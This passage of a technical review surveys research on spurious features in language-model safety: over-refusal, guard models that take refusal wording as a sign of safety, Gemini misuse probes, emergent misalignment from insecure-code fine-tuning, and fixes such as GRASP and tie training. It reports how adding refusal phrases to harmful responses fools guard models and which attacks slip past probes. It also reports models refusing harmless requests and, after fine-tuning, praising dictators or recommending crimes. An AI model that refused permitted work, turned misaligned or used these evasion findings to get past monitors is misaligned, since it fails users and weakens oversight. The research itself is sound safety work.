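| | Llama 3: harmless refused | Llama 3: harmful answered | Qwen2.5: harmless refused | Qwen2.5: harmful answered |
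|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before safety fine-tuning** | 6.5% | 83.4% | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| **With Alpaca** | 89.6% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| **With trigger-based examples** | 28.5% | 4.4% | 28.5% | 3.2% |

The Llama model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training with Alpaca, but 1% after training with the trigger-based examples. The 248 examples helped more than the 22,000 because they belong to the missing group, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On the harmless half of the benchmark JailbreakBench, however, the two models still refused 56% and 75% of requests, and both answered slightly more harmful requests than after training with Alpaca. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss refusals worded unusually.

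Ablating the refusal direction is another possible remedy for over-refusal, but it also suppresses refusals the model should make. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, involving text that may sound alarming. Ablation reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and had a smaller effect on over-refusals. Directions computed separately for each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the correct refusals.

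They conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different geometry, partly because the over-refusal direction, computed from harmless requests alone, had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the usual refusal direction. A single shared refusal feature could also produce this figure. If the usual direction is 2h + 2r, the over-refusal direction is 2r, and h and r are at right angles, the cosine is 0.41 when h is about 2.2 times as long as r. Stronger evidence is that the over-refusal direction differed from task to task, and that the activations of wrongly refused requests lay among those of other requests for the same task. A refusal direction can therefore also pick up the task.

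Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of refusal, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. They warn that this accuracy may only reflect differences in wording, since the two sets of prompts came from different datasets. The model has done little processing by the first layer, so a probe's accuracy there can help show how much of its success could be explained by surface features.

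### A missing group in guard-model data

Guard models that judge responses can learn a shortcut based on refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets used to train such models and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts had each label:

| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **WildGuardMix** | 10,651 | 0 |
| **GR-Train** | 19,636 | 114 |

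The imbalance probably arises because developers often take unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training. A response can contain both a refusal and harmful content, but WildGuardMix has no examples of this. A guard model trained on it can therefore classify a response as safe just because it contains refusal language.

Feng and colleagues tested guard models by adding refusal language to harmful responses without changing anything else. At least one of three refusal phrasings changed the verdict of the guard model trained on WildGuardMix to "unharmful" for 37.7% of the responses, while neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%. For two guard models trained on GR-Train, the figures were 21.7% and 16.0% with refusal language, against 5.0% and 5.7% with neutral sentences.

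Two guard models trained on another dataset, Aegis2, changed their verdicts for only about 5% of responses, close to their rates with neutral sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe responses that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining the risks or suggesting an alternative. These additions make refusal language less useful for recognizing safe responses, though they do not fill the missing group. The comparison is not controlled, since the guard models differ in more than their training data. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

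A guard model still needs to recognize refusals, so the aim is to stop it from using them as evidence about harm. Feng and colleagues found a small set of attention heads and neurons associated with this shortcut and suppressed them without retraining the models. Across seven guard models, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while scores for recognizing refusals changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The shortcut and the ability to recognize refusals therefore seem to depend on partly different components.

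### Harm probes in production

Broader training data can make harm probes good enough to deploy. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so the training data included "hard negatives", harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach worked. The training data for the probes in *False Sense of Security* lacked comparable examples.

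The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, and gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. All the test data differed in some way from the training data. The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the probe that they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
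|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms: ordinary short prompts** | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| **False alarms: short security requests** | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed: short attacks** | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| **Missed: attacks in very long prompts** | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| **Missed: attacks over several turns** | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| **Missed: attacks rewritten as stories** | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

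The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens, not necessarily because it learned a shortcut. A harmful request that takes up 20 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt has a weight of 1 in 45,000 in the average. The selected probe, which was trained only on shorter prompts, instead takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens, so surrounding text cannot dilute the signal. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but training took 22 times the resources.

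The selected probe had an error of 2.6% on the researchers' weighted measure, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.2% for the linear probe. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model because it uses activations that the model has already computed. A system combining the two did better than either alone, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the remaining 8% of prompts. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large. Google has since used the findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini.

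The remaining errors suggest that the probe still partly depends on how a request sounds. Its false-alarm rate was about ten times as high on harmless security requests as on ordinary prompts, even though its training data included such requests. It also missed far more attacks when another model had rewritten them as stories, which were absent from the training data. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

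## Keeping fine-tuning from learning the spurious feature

Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning can teach the language model itself a spurious feature along with the intended task. To prevent this, researchers have tried changing the activations during training, the weight updates or the training data.

### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators or recommending crimes, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. Its measured rate depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

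A control experiment used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone does not explain the misalignment.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain both results as shortcut learning. Writing insecure code is the task, and the persona of a malicious programmer is the spurious feature. The two are completely correlated because every training example contains both. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

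P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x),

where p ranges over the personas the model could adopt. Fine-tuning can fit the data by making the malicious persona more probable on every prompt, including prompts unlike the training data. If its probability on an everyday question rises from near zero to 0.2, and the persona answers harmfully half the time, 10% of the answers will be harmful. With the educational framing, the persona that becomes more probable is a teacher.

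Some independent evidence supports this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that was particularly effective at controlling the misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) also cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned on only one task. This resembles the simplicity bias of image networks.

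The control experiment is hard to interpret. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained with the educational framing still wrote insecure code at about the usual rate. They also gave some misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, so the framing may have tied the misalignment to a context instead of preventing it. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational framing had no protective effect. Models trained with it gave 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code without it.

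In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. The direction associated with misalignment also depended on the dataset. In one model, the cosine similarity between directions was 0.77 for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the insecure-code direction made the model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. A model may therefore learn a different shortcut from each dataset, and a direction found with one dataset may be useless or harmful for another.

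### Removing a direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Find directions that represent the unwanted concept, using principal components of the activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder.
2. Project these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning.
3. Stop the projection after training, so that the model can use the directions again.

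While a direction is removed, the model cannot reduce its loss by relying on it, so training is unlikely to strengthen that reliance. LEACE, by contrast, edits the activations that a probe or model then uses. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that, in a 32-billion-parameter coding model, CAFT reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5% with principal components and to 2.4% with sparse-autoencoder features. It also made the model worse at writing insecure code, the task it was supposed to learn.

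Nadaf ran a similar test with a subspace computed from the model before fine-tuning. He gave the model identical responses after prompts describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in its activations to define the subspace. Projecting it out during fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model's score for giving the harmful advice it was trained on also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any intervention that improved all answers would lower it. The test therefore cannot show whether the projection removed a spurious feature or stopped the model from learning the task.

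A milder approach penalizes chosen features only when fine-tuning moves them in the direction associated with misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses this method and reports that misalignment can return after prolonged training. The model may then be learning the same behaviour through other features.

### Blocking a pattern of weight changes

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the feature itself should stay in the model, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. Training should only stop the model from relying on it more than before. Their method is called GRASP, for "gradient projection of associated spurious patterns". It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction ΔW to each:

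1. Fine-tune the model normally and keep each correction ΔW.
2. Compute the top singular vectors u and v of each ΔW. These are the output and input directions, each of length one, for which uᵀΔWv is largest. Discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, replacing each gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), and the gradient g has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). The projected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (2, 4), so the projection blocks changes only to the link from one input direction to one output direction. Ablating the output direction from the activations would cancel the whole first row of the weight matrix, including what the model learned there in pretraining.

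GRASP needs no labels for the spurious feature, but its guarantee depends on three assumptions. The gradient from example i is assumed to be

gᵢ = αᵢ u_S v_Sᵀ + μ + ξᵢ,

where the first term comes from the spurious feature, μ is the average contribution of the task, and ξᵢ is the rest, which averages zero.

- **Coherence.** The spurious feature changes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength αᵢ > 0 varies.
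- **Task complexity.** The task's contribution is spread about evenly over r directions, as it might be if insecure code includes many kinds of vulnerability.
- **Surprise.** The average strength ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖, the overall size of μ, and τ/√N, where τ bounds the typical size of ξᵢ and N is the number of examples. The reasoning is that the pretrained model did not expect the feature to accompany the task, so the feature causes large updates.

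When the gradients are added together, the spurious part accumulates along one direction while the task is divided among many. The top singular vectors should therefore be close to u_S and v_S. The theorem states that

|u·u_S| · |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N)).

A value of 1 would mean perfect identification. If ᾱ is five times ‖μ‖, r is 16 and there is unlimited data, the bound is 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9. If ᾱ is instead half of ‖μ‖, with the same r and unlimited data, the bound is 0 and provides no guarantee.

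The measured weight changes suggest that the guarantee is weak in practice. In an experiment on bad medical advice, the largest singular value averaged 2.3 times the second largest. If the largest comes from the persona and the second largest from the strongest task direction, the bound is roughly 1 − 2/2.3, or 0.13. In the best layer the ratio was 7, which gives a bound of about 0.71. The method may still find the right direction, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

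The ZIN theorem shows that no method can identify the intended feature from inputs and labels alone. GRASP therefore adds an assumption, that the spurious feature is simpler than the task and more surprising to the pretrained model. The gradients contain information about what the pretrained model expected, which is missing from the fine-tuning data. But if the task is simpler and more surprising than the spurious feature, GRASP will stop the model from learning the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the singular vectors before deciding whether to remove them, which brings back some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

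### How well GRASP works

For the coding model, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They counted misaligned answers twice, once including incoherent answers and once excluding them. The model's task was to write insecure code, and the last column shows how often it did so on held-out coding prompts.

| | Misaligned, coherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code |
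|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary fine-tuning** | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| **CAFT, principal components** | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| **CAFT, sparse autoencoder** | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| **Labelled direction, 1 epoch** | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| **Labelled direction, 2 epochs** | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| **GRASP, 2 epochs** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| **GRASP, 3 epochs** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

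After three epochs (passes through the training data), GRASP had kept 98% of the ordinary model's task performance. After two epochs, about as long as the ordinary model trained for, it scored slightly below CAFT with a sparse autoencoder on the task. The method in the "labelled direction" rows also projects gradients, but its direction is the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment returned in the second epoch with that direction but not with GRASP's, so the weight change seems to be a better guide than the difference of means to what training must block.

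In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model's score for following the training data's style of medical advice was 2.28 out of 5, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Ablating activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85, so each method did better on one measure.

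A third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned right politically. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

Gradient projection worked much less well for Nadaf. Blocking weight updates along the persona subspace left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. That subspace came from activations, so the failure is broadly consistent with the poor results of the labelled direction. Nadaf also tried a method closer to GRASP, blocking weight directions shared by three models that had already become misaligned, but this reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP computes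 its directions from the same dataset it then trains on, which may matter if each dataset teaches a different shortcut. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same model and data.

### Adding examples that contradict the shortcut

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. One defence mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data. These answers supply a group missing from the customer's data, examples of the model answering without the malicious persona. The researchers preferred answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. They left out refusals because including them made the model's other answers less coherent. The added answers made up 5% of the data.

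Across four harmful datasets, the added examples reduced misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model by 94.3% on average, with little effect on the narrow behaviour it was trained on. Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights change less to produce it, reduced misalignment by 96.6% but often suppressed the narrow behaviour too. On the legal dataset, harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9% with the added direction, but only to 21.7% with the added examples. In a separate test, the added direction lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning on mathematics from 91% to 38%.

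These percentages depend on the benchmark. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured misalignment, and that this explains much of the disagreement over whether adding benign data works.

### Preference training and ties

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. In 2025, researchers compared all three at spurious-correlation levels of 10% and 90%, on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Performance was often worse at 90%. No method was best throughout; DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better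 on complex tasks with a lot of context.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse why DPO can learn a spurious feature even with unlimited data. They assume that a model scores answers by a weighted sum of features and that the differences in score are small. Suppose there is one relevant feature and one irrelevant one. For each pair, take the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's, scaled so that each difference has a mean square of 1. Let m_c and m_s be the average differences in the relevant and irrelevant features, and r the average of their product. The weights that DPO learns are then proportional to

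relevant: (m_c − r·m_s)/(1 − r²), irrelevant: (m_s − r·m_c)/(1 − r²).

With m_c = 0.5, m_s = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the weight is 0.4 on the relevant feature and 0.2 on the irrelevant one. More data from the same source would not change these weights. But the weight on the irrelevant feature is zero if m_s = r·m_c, which happens when people judge only by the relevant feature and the irrelevant one is linearly related to it. The problem is therefore most likely when the irrelevant feature has its own effect on the labels, as when people prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

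Their remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, and picks the preferred answer at random. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the average loss over both possible labels is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where σ is the logistic function. This is 0.69 at m = 0 and 1.13 at m = 2, so training reduces the difference. On a tie, the difference can come only from irrelevant features. Suppose a quarter of the pairs in the example are ties whose irrelevant difference has a mean square of 5. The irrelevant weight falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and the relevant one rises from 0.4 to 0.47. Nobody has to name the irrelevant features, provided the ties differ in them.

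Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size were only correlated with quality. Ordinary DPO was 92% accurate when the correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. Adding ties to the training data gave accuracies of 92%, 83% and 87%. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found that the most useful ties are usually those on which the trained model's scores differ most. Choosing these reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

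*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies related ideas to factual content, with writing style as the spurious feature. It labels ties in favour of the style that the other pairs disfavour, which makes the average style difference zero at the start of training. This does not remove the effect of a correlation between style and facts across pairs.

### Honesty and refusal after fine-tuning

The GRASP and tie-training experiments measured the models' answers, not whether an honesty or refusal direction was easier to isolate after training. The closest evidence is a count of refusals in the medical experiment. The GRASP model refused 10 of 800 general prompts, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model refused 65 when the unwanted direction was ablated at inference. This shows that the ablation had a side effect on refusal, but not that GRASP made the refusal direction easier to isolate.

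GRASP could work against honesty training. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer honestly about medicine, law and history. The examples all share honesty but vary in subject, so GRASP might identify honesty as the spurious feature and block it. The same problem could arise when safety training teaches a model to refuse many kinds of harmful request. Someone would have to recognize what the direction represents before deciding whether to block it.

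Tie training avoids this confusion because the ties specify which features should not matter. Training on two equally honest answers, one evasive in tone and one plain, would teach the model to give tone less weight. But someone has to judge that the answers are equally honest. If the judges go by plausibility, they may pair an honest answer with an equally plausible lie, and labeling that pair at random would teach the model to give honesty less weight.

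Better behaviour would not show whether the features had become easier to separate. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona subspace, then computed the subspace again. About 97% of it lay within the directions the edit was supposed to have cleared, and adding it to the activations brought back misalignment at the same strength as before. To test separability directly for honesty, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, one with GRASP or ties and one without. They could then train the same kind of group-balanced honesty probe on each copy and compare the probes' accuracy on true answers that break an instruction and false answers that follow it.
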